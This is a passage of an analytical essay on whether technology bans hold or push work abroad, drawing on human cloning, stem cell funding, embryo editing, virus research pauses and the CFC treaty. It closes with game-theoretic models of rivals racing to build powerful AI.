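The technical explanation is therefore nearly sufficient for the years up to 2013 and weaker afterwards. In 2001 a *Wired* cover story predicted that somebody would clone a human within twelve months, and quoted the president of Infigen, a cloning company, calling the work "too bloody easy". Karpf notes that Infigen lost a patent dispute in 2003 and closed. Predictions like these failed mainly because the forecasters were wrong about the science, so their failure is little evidence of what a ban can do to people who know how to get round it. A proper test of restraint began only around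 2013, or 2018 if we require a primate birth.

### Law, reputation or indifference

Around 2000, several people were promising to clone a person, though it was probably impossible then. Greely could find nobody promising this by 2020, when it might have been possible. He finds this strange and invites readers to send him an explanation.

Law alone cannot explain that puzzle. Most of the bans were in place before Antinori, Zavos and Clonaid made their announcements, and the law hardly changed over the following two decades, so it cannot explain why would-be cloners were publicizing their plans in 2001 but not in 2020. Nor does it explain why nobody set up in a country without a ban. It may well explain why no clinic tried openly in Britain or Japan, and the closure of the Nitro laboratory shows that a regulator could act even without a specific statute.

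Professional sanctions reach further than law because they affect the people with the skills wherever they work. In 1998 *Wired* printed a short story in which a team of biologists at the University of Pennsylvania secretly clones a child. Karpf points out that, though the story omits it, the whole team would have to lie to the university's ethics board and falsify its annual reports. If anybody talked, the professors would lose their jobs and the junior researchers would never find another, all for a procedure that had taken 277 attempts in sheep. Scientists who cloned embryos for research also had a reason to avoid cloning people. Ian Wilmut, who led the Dolly team, and the biologist Rudolph Jaenisch warned in 2001 that failed attempts to do so could turn the public against stem cell research. Mitalipov, who could make cloned embryos, never tried to start a pregnancy with one.

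This would leave people who want to clone humans unable to find competent staff willing to help, which is roughly what we see. Sanctions do not deter everyone, though. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose embryos he had edited, despite very similar norms, and went to prison for it. As far as anyone knows, no skilled scientist has been willing to take that kind of risk for cloning.

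Perhaps the difference is that so few people want a clone. Infertile couples who want a child can usually use donated eggs or sperm, and cloning adds only a genetic tie to one parent, at a terrible risk to the child. Alison Murdoch, whose team made the British embryo, opposed a ban on reproductive cloning, but BioEdge quotes her as saying she could not see "a good clinical need" for it. Greely sees no compelling reason to clone a person, according to Diena.lt's *Mokslininkai pripažino* (a Lithuanian article of January 2026). Firms that legally clone dogs and horses have stayed in business, but the market is small. Public interest has also faded. BioEdge's *US bioethics group calls for cloning ban* noted in 2015 that most news stories about cloning concerned credit cards.

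Weak demand is an imperfect explanation for the restraint. In principle, one billionaire with a good doctor would be enough to produce a clone. Greely observes that egocentric billionaires have become more numerous, and there are still grieving parents. Demand also depends partly on the restraint it is supposed to explain, since the low demand we see today follows twenty-odd years of laws, disgust and bad safety data. Someone who would order a clone from a respectable hospital may not want one from a clandestine clinic, and might never mention the wish if friends would find it repulsive.

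The explanations make different predictions, so better evidence could pull them apart:

- If the science is the obstacle, attempts should appear once somebody can clone monkeys reliably from adult cells. Continued absence after that would count against the technical explanation.
- If law is the obstacle, attempts should cluster in countries without bans, or follow the repeal of one.
- Letters from would-be clients to fertility clinics and pet-cloning firms would help to separate sanctions from indifference. A thick file of serious offers that skilled people had refused would point to sanctions, and an empty file to indifference.
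- A survey could ask infertile couples and bereaved parents whether they would use cloning if it were legal and as safe as ordinary fertility treatment. Many answers of yes would mean that danger and disapproval are suppressing a demand that exists.

The clinic letters would be the most useful of these, but nobody seems to have gathered them. It is also possible that a cloned child is alive and the family has kept quiet. The evidence supports only the claim that no attempt has come to light.

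I think technical failure was the main barrier to human cloning before 2013. Since then, weak demand and the reluctance of skilled people have probably mattered more than laws. I am not confident about the second claim, because the period is short and hardly anyone has tested the barriers.

### A new reason to want a clone

Events in 2025 and 2026 suggest one way demand might change. In *Ethically Sourced “Spare” Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine*, Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi (March 2025) discussed using stem cells to grow "bodyoids", human or animal bodies with no capacity for consciousness, as a source of organs for transplant. They thought the ethical concerns were substantial, especially for human bodies.

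A year later MIT Technology Review reported on a pitch by John Schloendorn, the founder of the start-up R3 Bio. According to a summary by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns on genetic technologies, he had described "brainless clones" that would serve as backup bodies. A client might take a kidney from the clone or, one day, have their own brain moved into it. R3's named investors include the billionaire Tim Draper. The company denies the story. Silicon Canals' *Silicon Valley startup backed by Tim Draper pitches growing brainless human clones* quotes it as calling any allegation of intent to create human clones "categorically false", but also mentions a 2023 letter, signed by Schloendorn, that discussed "body replacement cloning". R3 has also said that it works with microscopic structures in cell culture and uses no live primates. Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No,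 Corporately* (2026) mocks that statement for not addressing whether the reporting was accurate.

Whatever the truth about R3, no one has reported a cloned human body. The episode matters because its motive, a longer life, appeals to nearly everybody, including the very rich, whereas few people want a copy of themselves as a child. If that use ever looked feasible, the bans would lose the protection that weak demand has given them. The wording of some laws would also matter. Japan's prohibition, for example, covers transfer to a human or animal uterus, so a body grown outside one might fall under a different rule.

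Research cloning now has a commercial promoter. In a February 2026 press release, *Would You Clone Yourself for a Cure?*, the South Korean company Clonell Therapeutics proposes to treat 34 conditions, including ageing, with cells from cloned embryos. These are the company's own claims, and they deserve scepticism because it offers to cure both Alzheimer's disease and ageing with the same product. Its chief scientist, Hyo-Sang Lee, was a member of the Oregon team that succeeded in 2013, so he knows how to make a cloned human embryo. The company has a business reason to make such embryos, yet it publicly rules out ever transferring one to a woman.

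### Rhetoric, or a technology nobody wanted

Karpf thinks the inevitability of cloning was never more than a framing device. In his view, the case for copying people was weak on its merits, so its promoters changed the question from whether to when. He argues that a government can steer a whole field by withholding money and putting up legal obstacles, because basic research is slow and costly, and private investors will accept a known risk but avoid deep uncertainty. On this account, the 1997 funding ban mattered even though it left Seed free to carry on.

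The mechanism fits the first decade better than the years that followed. American scientists did clone human embryos, sixteen years after Clinton cut off federal money, so a lack of basic research on embryos cannot explain the absence of births since then.

Sandberg's explanation, that restrictions held because hardly anyone wanted clones, does not depend on such a mechanism. On the supply side, Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, observed that he knew of no well-funded company that had ever tried to clone a human, whereas several were already trying hard to build general AI. He therefore doubted that a taboo could stop general AI as it had apparently stopped cloning, though he allowed that he might be wrong about the history. He seems to be right, at least about well-funded companies. Clonaid, whose science is unproven, had few resources, and Seed had almost none.

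The two readings overlap more than they seem to. Karpf is right that confident talk of inevitability was poor evidence, and Sandberg and Barnett can accept that. They disagree about what would have happened if, in 2013, a million couples had wanted clones and three large companies had been competing to supply them. Karpf's account suggests that public institutions could still have prevented cloning, and Sandberg's suggests that they would have struggled to. We can't tell from the history of human cloning which is right, because nothing like that pressure ever arose.

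Cloned embryos provide a slightly better test. Scientists wanted research cloning badly, at least until 2006 and 2007, when Shinya Yamanaka and others learned to turn ordinary cells into something very like embryonic stem cells without using eggs or embryos. Opponents wanted to stop research cloning too, and the General Assembly's declaration referred to all forms of cloning, but the research went ahead. Well-equipped people thus took the steps they wanted to take, while apparently none took the final step of producing a cloned baby, which hardly any of them wanted. This supports Sandberg's view. However, opposition to research cloning was also much weaker than opposition to cloned babies, and governments such as Japan's deliberately left room for it, so the comparison is imperfect. For someone who hopes to restrain a technology in high demand, the history of cloning gives a reason to distrust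 promises that the technology is about to arrive, but very little assurance that a ban would survive once the technology was feasible.

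## When a ban moves work to another country

The would-be cloners who announced moves abroad were a poor test of whether bans push work to other countries, because few people wanted clones and those promising them lacked the skill. Embryonic stem cells and refrigerants had competent suppliers and eager customers, so a ban on either could have moved a good deal of work abroad. Whether that defeats the purpose of a ban depends on how much work moves and how dangerous it is in the new country.

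### The arithmetic of leakage

Suppose a ban stops R projects in the country that passes it. A share L of them, the leakage rate, reappears abroad, where each is k times as dangerous as it would have been at home. If one project at home carries one unit of risk, the ban removes R units and adds back R × L × k, so total risk falls by

R(1 − Lk).

If a country bans 100 projects that each carry one unit of risk, and the leakage rate (L) is 30%, then 30 projects move abroad. If work abroad is twice as dangerous (k = 2), those 30 projects carry 60 units of risk, and the ban cuts the total by 40. If it is four times as dangerous, they carry 120 units, and the ban raises the total by 20. The ban breaks even when k equals 1/L, which is about 3.3 here. People who say that somebody elsewhere will do the work anyway usually assume that all of it will move (L = 1), in which case the ban helps only if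 the work is safer abroad. At a leakage rate of 10%, the work would have to become more than ten times as dangerous before the ban did harm.

The usual worry is that k is well above 1, because the host country has weaker inspections or because people evading a law hide their accidents. It can also be below 1 if the work moves to a country that allows it under strict licensing.

The projects that move abroad may be riskier than average. If a ban covers 90 careful projects that carry one unit of risk each and ten reckless ones that carry five each, and only the reckless ten move, the leakage rate is 10% by number of projects. But those ten carried 50 of the original 140 units, so the rate is 36% by risk. The ban increases total risk if moving makes them more than 2.8 times as dangerous.

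L can also be above 1 or below 0. News of a ban may encourage another government to invest in the field and start new projects, which can push L above 1. Or other governments may copy the ban and stop work unconnected to the first country, which can make L negative. Japan's law against cloning, passed after Seed said he would go there, may be a small example. The formula also leaves out time. A team that needs three years to rebuild its laboratory abroad counts as full leakage, even though the ban has delayed its work by three years.

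Measuring L requires estimating what would have happened without the ban, usually by finding a similar field that the ban didn't cover.

### American limits on stem cell funding

Researchers have studied this effect most carefully for human embryonic stem cells. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998, using money from the company Geron because Congress had barred federal support for research that destroys embryos. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal grants for work on existing cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory) but not on newer ones.

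Bush's policy limited only federal funding, though people often call it a ban. Scientists could still make new stem cell lines with money from a donor or a state. Bush also released the field's first federal grants, although Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, noted that only 21 lines had approval five years later, compared with the more than sixty Bush had mentioned. Scientists who wanted newer lines could therefore look for a donor at home before looking for a job abroad. The main inconvenience was that anyone who also held federal grants had to run two separate laboratories.

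Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by counting later papers that cited 16 landmark papers on human embryonic stem cells, as a measure of how much research built on each discovery. They compared citing papers from the United States with those from elsewhere, before and after 2001, and did the same for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. They chose RNA interference because it also began with an American breakthrough in 1998, the Bush policy did not apply to it, and laboratories could not easily switch from one field to the other. Subtracting the change in RNA interference removes trends common to both fields, such as the growth of science in Asia.

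| Period | American stem cell research relative to the rest of the world |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |
| 2007 alone | no statistically significant gap |

The recovery was uneven. In the years after the announcement, output fell by an average of about 33% at the top 25 American universities and 46% at other institutions, and the top universities later recovered almost completely. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dropped in 2001 but showed no effect after that. Furman and colleagues conclude that well-connected scientists found private money or partners in less restrictive countries, and that this was harder for poorer institutions.

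We cannot calculate L from these figures, because they measure American output relative to foreign output. Suppose each side would otherwise have published 100 papers. If American output falls to 60 and foreign output stays at 100, the United States ends up 40% behind with no leakage. If American output falls to 75 and the missing 25 papers are published abroad, foreign output rises to 125, and the United States is again 40% behind, but with total leakage.

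Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, dispute that the policy significantly reduced American research overall. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells and compared each country's share of them with its share of papers in two unrestricted fields. They also sorted other countries by whether their rules or customs constrained the research, and the ten constrained countries included Germany, Japan, France and Italy.

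| Share of papers, about 1999–2010 | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with constrained policies | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The disagreement over the United States is smaller than it sounds. Vakili and colleagues also found that American research lagged in the early 2000s and then caught up. A total for the whole decade hides the early lag because most of the papers came after 2003. The citation study is better evidence about those first years because it tracked the change year by year and allowed for trends in a comparison field.

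The constrained countries are better evidence about real prohibitions, since most of them made at least some of this research illegal. Their share of it was less than half their share in the other two fields. The work may have moved to the flexible countries, or it may simply have stopped. Shares always add up to 100%, so if German scientists stop, everyone else's share rises even if nobody moves.

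The table reveals little about leakage, because two reasonable comparison fields give opposite answers in a rough calculation. One comparison uses other stem cell research to estimate what each group would have published. If the constrained countries cut back to 11% of the total and nobody replaced their lost papers, the flexible countries would have 53% and the United States 36%, very close to the real figures of 54% and 34%. That implies about zero leakage. The other comparison uses RNA interference. If the flexible countries picked up everything the constrained countries dropped, they would have 51% and the United States 34%, which is also close but implies nearly total leakage.

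The best sign of displacement is in the making of new cell lines, the one activity that Bush's policy targeted. Vakili and colleagues cite an analysis by Moon and Cho, who found that the United States lost ground in this work while countries with flexible rules gained it, most clearly between 2002 and 2005. The work accounted for under a tenth of the field's papers. In interviews, people working on regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil also called it a strategic field to enter because countries such as the United States were holding back. Projects that began for that reason would count towards L even if no American scientist moved.

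### Did the scientists leave?

In a 2005 survey, Levine asked American stem cell scientists whether they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years to continue their work elsewhere. About 34% of those who led laboratories said yes, compared with 21% in less controversial biomedical fields. Stem cell scientists in states with restrictive laws were more likely than those in other states to expect a move, even after he allowed for age and tenure. But only 35% of the stem cell scientists he contacted gave usable answers, and people thinking of leaving may have been more likely to reply. Those who expected to move could also have meant a move within the same city rather than to another country.

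BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* describes research in *Nature Biotechnology* which found that American stem cell scientists were more likely than other biomedical scientists to have received job offers, especially from overseas. The most widely cited departure was that of Roger Pedersen, who left the University of California at San Francisco for Britain in 2001. He decided to leave before Bush announced the policy, and gave political uncertainty as a main reason.

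No general exodus followed. Judging by the addresses on their papers, American scientists who worked on human embryonic stem cells moved abroad somewhat more often in 2003, but the rise was brief and may have been due to chance. In November 2004 Californians voted to spend $3 billion on stem cell research, and the share of moving scientists in the field who chose California rose from about 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006. Sandberg describes the states' funding as a response to the fear that research would move overseas. Much of the movement was therefore within the United States, which was possible only because Washington had restricted federal funding and left the states free to spend their own money. A nationwide criminal ban would have removed that option and given determined scientists a stronger reason to emigrate.

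### When the patient travels

Fertility clinics can also get around a ban by sending one step of a treatment abroad and keeping the rest at home, as happened with mitochondrial replacement. Mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, have a little DNA of their own, and children inherit it from their mothers. If a mother's mitochondrial DNA has a serious fault, a doctor can take a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria and replace its chromosomes with the mother's, so the child has DNA from three people.

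In December 2015, the US Congress attached a condition to the budget that stopped the FDA from considering a trial of such methods. John Zhang, who runs a fertility clinic in New York, was treating a Jordanian woman who carried the mutation for Leigh syndrome, a fatal disease of the nervous system that had killed two of her children. His team made the embryo in New York and transferred it to her uterus in Mexico, and a boy was born in April 2016. Zhang said he chose Mexico because it had no rules on the matter, but Mexican legal scholars later argued that it did and that he had broken them.

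The ban therefore moved only a small part of the work abroad. The skilled work stayed in Manhattan, and the step that moved was one a doctor can perform in any fertility clinic. Moving that step probably also raised k. The parents declined further tests of the boy's mitochondria unless he needed them medically, so doctors lost much of what they could have learned from the first case. In August 2017 the FDA sent Zhang a letter telling him to stop marketing the technique. Clinics in Ukraine and Greece have since used similar methods to treat infertility.

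Britain had made the treatment legal in 2015, under a regulator that approves each patient, and in July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births. Someone who left the United States for that programme would have found closer supervision and long-term follow-up in a more permissive country. How dangerous it is for work to move abroad depends on the rules at the destination, and a country that permits something may regulate it better than one that refuses to review it.

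### Embryo editing from He Jiankui to the start-ups

He Jiankui's gene-edited babies are a poor example of displacement, though people often cite them as one. He had trained at American universities, but he was a Chinese scientist working at a Chinese university. Guidelines from 2003 already barred Chinese fertility clinics from doing what he did, but they carried no clear criminal penalty. A court found that he had used forged ethics papers, and in December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. It also convicted two colleagues. China then added a specific offence to its criminal code, effective March 2021, which closed a legal gap in a country where many people could do the work.

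There was also some interest in editing embryos outside China. Within days of He's announcement, a fertility clinic in Dubai emailed him to ask whether he could teach its staff to do it, according to William Hurlbut, an American bioethicist who was in touch with him. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos for couples who would otherwise have deaf children. Russia's health ministry said this would be premature, and no birth followed.

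Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three American start-ups that in 2025 hoped to develop embryo editing and perhaps use it in pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who used to edit embryos for research in Oregon, told Undark that in six years in the field he had seen no sign of anyone pushing it towards the clinic until several companies appeared at once. US law is the obvious obstacle, but Undark suggests that a company could avoid it by selling the service in a country with laxer rules.

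The companies have done something more modest so far. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, after what its co-founder Cathy Tie called a conflict between the founders. She then started Origin Genomics in New York. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a laboratory she showed reporters, which takes stem cells from donated embryos with inherited mutations and tests whether editing can correct them. Tie was once personally involved with He Jiankui, but says he has no part in Origin. She told NPR she hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to let the FDA consider trials, so her stated plan is to change US law.

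*Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian article on Bibaleze.si that relays reports from *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Independent*, says that the San Francisco company Preventive has raised $30 million and has considered doing its early research in countries with more permissive rules, possibly the United Arab Emirates. Its investors include Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and his husband Oliver Mulherin. The founder, Lucas Harrington, says that Preventive has no present plans to start a pregnancy and will publish its safety results, good or bad, before it considers clinical trials. The evidence that Preventive has considered going abroad is second-hand, and none of these reports describes any of the companies transferring an edited embryo to a woman, at home or elsewhere.

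Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that he thinks the companies' real business is improving babies. The law professor R. Alta Charo said she feared "genome-editing tourism", in which patients travel to clinics in loosely regulated countries. That fear is more plausible than a similar fear about cloning, because at least some patients clearly want the service. Nicole Ezra, who inherited a mutation that causes bowel cancer, had most of her large intestine removed at 13. After several rounds of fertility treatment, she and her husband Asaf have had one healthy embryo, and she miscarried. They have donated three affected embryos to Origin and invested in the company. If a foreign clinic could show that the method was safe, couples like them would have a strong reason to travel there.

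### Pauses on dangerous virus research

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new or stronger ability. The controversial experiments could help a dangerous virus spread between people. Scientists defend them as a way to learn what to watch for in nature. In October 2014 the American government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, and asked scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about twenty projects at first, but officials soon let roughly half continue. It ended in December 2017, when a system for reviewing risky proposals replaced it.

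Critics say the pause pushed this research to China. They point to a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York organisation, which passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for work on bat coronaviruses. The grant began in mid-2014, before the pause, so its timing does not support the simple claim that the pause moved the work abroad. In 2016 NIH officials asked whether some of the planned experiments fell under the pause, and accepted EcoHealth's argument that they did not. Some virologists think the experiments were plainly gain-of-function research, and others think they were not. If they were, the government failed to apply its own rule to work it was funding abroad, which is a serious failure but a different problem from a ban that drives scientists out of the country.

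A proper estimate would require following the paused projects and the people who ran them, and checking whether the same experiments appeared in other countries sooner than they would have otherwise. Even a careful count would be very uncertain, because there were only about twenty projects and many were soon exempt. We also cannot assume that L was low, since several countries had suitable laboratories and their own reasons to study these viruses.

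The value of k matters more here than for stem cells, because an accident in a badly run laboratory abroad could start an epidemic that reaches the country with the ban. Even with a leakage rate of 10%, a ban would increase the total risk if the work moved somewhere more than ten times as likely to have an accident. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, as well as a new pause at home. The order prevents American money from paying for displaced work, but it doesn't stop foreign governments from funding that work themselves.

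### How the ozone treaty kept production from moving

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, useful chemicals for refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, but they destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. A tonne of CFC does the same damage wherever it escapes, so k is 1 and a ban helps unless all the lost production moves elsewhere. Factories can move, and the governments that negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987 knew that a country outside the treaty could attract them.

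The Montreal Protocol discouraged CFC producers from moving to non-member countries by restricting trade with those countries. From 1990 it forbade members to import CFCs from non-members, and it later stopped exports to them and imports of goods such as refrigerators that contained CFCs. A factory that moved outside the treaty would therefore lose its largest markets. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the trade rules also made joining more attractive with each new member, because a government that stays out gives up little trade when few countries belong but a great deal once most large economies have joined. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty.

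Poorer countries needed another reason to join, since they had done little of the damage and wanted refrigerators too. The protocol gave those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person an extra ten years. In 1990 the richer members also agreed to a fund that pays the added cost of switching to substitutes, and they have since put several billion dollars into it. The extra time also led to smuggling. Rich countries had to stop nearly all production by 1996 but poorer ones had until 2010, and in the years between, smugglers sold CFCs to people in the United States who still had old air conditioners to refill.

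A more serious breach came after the final deadline. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that atmospheric CFC-11, a chemical used mainly to make foam, was falling much more slowly than it should have been. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, after 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then visited Chinese foam makers, several of whom admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions from eastern China had grown by about 7,000 tonnes a year.

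China's government inspected factories and closed illegal producers. By 2019, annual emissions from eastern China had dropped by about 10,000 tonnes from their 2014–2017 level, to around 5,000 tonnes. Global annual emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019.

China had banned CFC-11 too, so this was strictly a case of cheating inside a member country, but it still indicates how much forbidden production a well-designed ban can let through. Global emissions of CFC-11 had peaked at roughly 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s, so the illicit increase was about 4% of the peak. It lasted about five years before scientists published evidence of it, and emissions fell soon afterwards. Slow detection did limited harm because ozone damage builds up gradually and 13,000 tonnes a year was too little to undo what the treaty had achieved. Five years of undetected work on a dangerous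 virus could do much more harm.

### What raises or lowers leakage

Monitoring stations hundreds of kilometres from the factory could detect CFC-11 because the gas drifts. Embryo editing leaves no such trace and is much easier to move. Tie showed NPR a storage tank and lifted out a rack that can hold 40 embryos. Before he co-founded Preventive, Harrington estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, and most large cities already have clinics that would perform the transfer. This portability raises L regardless of the law.

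Skilled people are harder to move than their materials. When Levine asked heads of stem cell laboratories what would matter most in deciding whether to relocate, 37% chose the network of collaborators at the new place and only 15% chose state funding for their field. A permissive country without good laboratories will therefore attract few of them. Scientists can also move part of a project abroad by working with partners there, which a count of emigrants would miss. Between 2002 and 2010, American researchers on human embryonic stem cells worked with partners in countries with flexible rules 3.9 times as often as with partners in countries with restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in two other fields.

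Trade rules worked against CFCs because the buyers stayed at home and the goods had to cross a border. With medical treatment, the buyer can travel instead, and customs rules can't stop a patient from coming home pregnant. Companies still have reasons to want the home market. An offshore clinic can serve only people who can afford to travel and are willing to trust it, and investors may prefer a smaller chance of selling to the whole United States. That may be part of why Origin is trying to persuade Congress, though Tie says her reasons are safety and oversight.

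A government can also punish its citizens for what they do abroad. German scientists once feared prosecution at home for joining foreign projects on embryonic stem cells that German law did not allow. Parliament removed that threat in 2008. During the decade, Germans made up 8% of American researchers' foreign partners in this field, compared with 12% for other stem cells and 10% for RNA interference. The lower share is consistent with the threat discouraging some of them, but the restrictions inside Germany could explain it equally well. Professional penalties like those that would-be cloners faced can also apply to work done abroad, and they do not require a prosecutor.

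Sanctions of this kind lower L, but they can raise k, because people who fear punishment at home have more to hide. A law on embryo editing would do better to punish only the doctors, because parents who feared prosecution might keep their child away from examinations that could reveal a mistake in the editing.

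## Races between rivals who both fear the outcome

The racing objection is that a side that holds back lets a less careful rival finish first. This differs from the concern that a ban will push work abroad, as a ban on embryo editing might send a company to another country. In a race, the rival is already at work, so one side's restraint can change who finishes first and what precautions the winner takes even if no work moves abroad.

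Two simple games describe rivals who would both prefer that nobody raced. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. In a stag hunt, each side wants to hold back if the other holds back, and to race if the other races. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone. Rivals in a stag hunt need only enough confidence in each other to hold back, while those in a prisoner's dilemma need something that changes their incentives, such as an agreement with penalties.

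### When holding back pays

Carlsmith gives an example of two countries that could each build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He supposes a 50% chance of human extinction if you build it first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither of you rushes. He puts no values on the outcomes in which people survive, so we have to add some to see which game this is. Let extinction score 0, a world order led by you 1, one led by your rival 0.5, and a shared one 0.75. Assume also that if both of you rush, each comes first half the time. Your expected scores are then:

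| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| You rush | 0.5 | 0.35 |

If both hold back, for example, there is a 90% chance of a shared order worth 0.75, which comes to 0.675. If the rival sees the mirror image of this table, the game is a stag hunt. (Each side then believes that the other would build the more dangerous machine, and at least one of them is mistaken, but people act on what they believe.)

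Holding back can be the better choice even if you aren't sure your rival will do the same. Rushing leaves you 0.175 worse off than holding back if your rival holds back, and holding back leaves you 0.15 worse off than rushing if your rival rushes. If q is the probability that your rival holds back, restraint is better when 0.175q is greater than 0.15(1 − q), or when q is above about 46%. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling in such a game. If both sides put q at 40%, both will rush, and each will think the other's rushing proved it right.

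The result depends heavily on how much the two sides dislike each other. If the risks stay the same but the score of the rival's order drops to 0.1 and that of a shared order to 0.5, you get 0.45 if both sides hold back, 0.5 if only you rush, 0.04 if only the rival rushes, and 0.27 if both rush. Rushing is better whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. With Carlsmith's risks, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when a shared order is worth less than about 0.56 of your own.

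Racing can be a mistake even against a rival who races. In the first table, only the winner's machine matters. Suppose that when both sides rush, both machines get built, and each can independently cause extinction. People then survive only 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.4), and if the surviving order is worth 0.75 on average, your score is 0.15. Holding back while the rival rushed would score 0.2, so restraint is now the better choice whatever the rival does. Carlsmith also mentions this possibility, though he doesn't claim that the real incentives favour slowing down without enforcement.

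Others treat these races as a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each of two competing economies the utility m − ψm′, where m is its own AI capability, m′ is its opponent's, and ψ measures their rivalry. Work on safety slows capability, so each economy cuts safety to the minimum. This follows almost directly from the formula, because more capability always raises utility by the same amount and no term represents a catastrophe that would destroy both sides. The paper argues that the danger of domination is immediate, while the danger from unsafe AI lies in the future. Some governments may well think this way, but the model leaves out the fear that makes restraint attractive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in order to dispute it, and argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

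Some of the people in the race describe their own preferences in stag-hunt terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. His worry about enforcement suggests that he expects somebody to break such an agreement. A chief executive also risks very little by endorsing a pause that he thinks will never happen.

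### Arms races and suicide races

Grace argues that people who call AI development an arms race have usually not checked whether the incentives match. In her version of an ordinary arms race, a side loses one unit by building weapons and takes ten units from the other side if it ends up with more. A side that builds alone therefore gains 9, and a side that doesn't build when the other does loses 10. If both build, each has wasted one unit. Building is better whatever the other side does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

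She then changes one rule to create what she calls the suicide race, in which everyone loses ten units if anybody builds. A builder also loses the cost of building, so nobody has a reason to build, even if the other side is going to. Someone who believes that powerful AI means near-certain death therefore gains nothing by building it first.

Her third game lies between these two, with a 50% chance that building destroys everything and a 50% chance that the ordinary arms race resumes. Your best choice is to do whatever the other side does. If it holds back, you score 0 by holding back and −1 by building. If it builds, you score −6 by building and −10 by holding back.

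If we let the chance of destruction vary and keep her other numbers, the game changes twice:

| Chance that building destroys everything | What each side should do |
|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build, whatever the other side does |
| Between 45% and 90% | Do the same as the other side |
| Above 90% | Hold back, whatever the other side does |

The trust each side needs in order to hold back also falls as the danger grows. At a 50% chance of destruction, holding back is the better choice only if you are more than 80% confident that the other side will too. At a 70% chance, about 29% confidence is enough.

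These cutoffs depend on invented stakes, as Grace acknowledges. Ten units is an oddly small loss to assign to human extinction. If extinction counted as a loss of 1,000 units, a far smaller chance of it would make holding back worthwhile. Her argument establishes only that rivalry by itself doesn't create an arms race.

### How careful the racers will be

Developers choose whether to race and how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the second choice for n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at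 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But the team would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

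s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams each choose 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams know more. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
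| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer in every case. More teams make it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters far more than risk-taking. For example, when the importance of skill relative to risk-taking (μ) is 6 and enmity (e) is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

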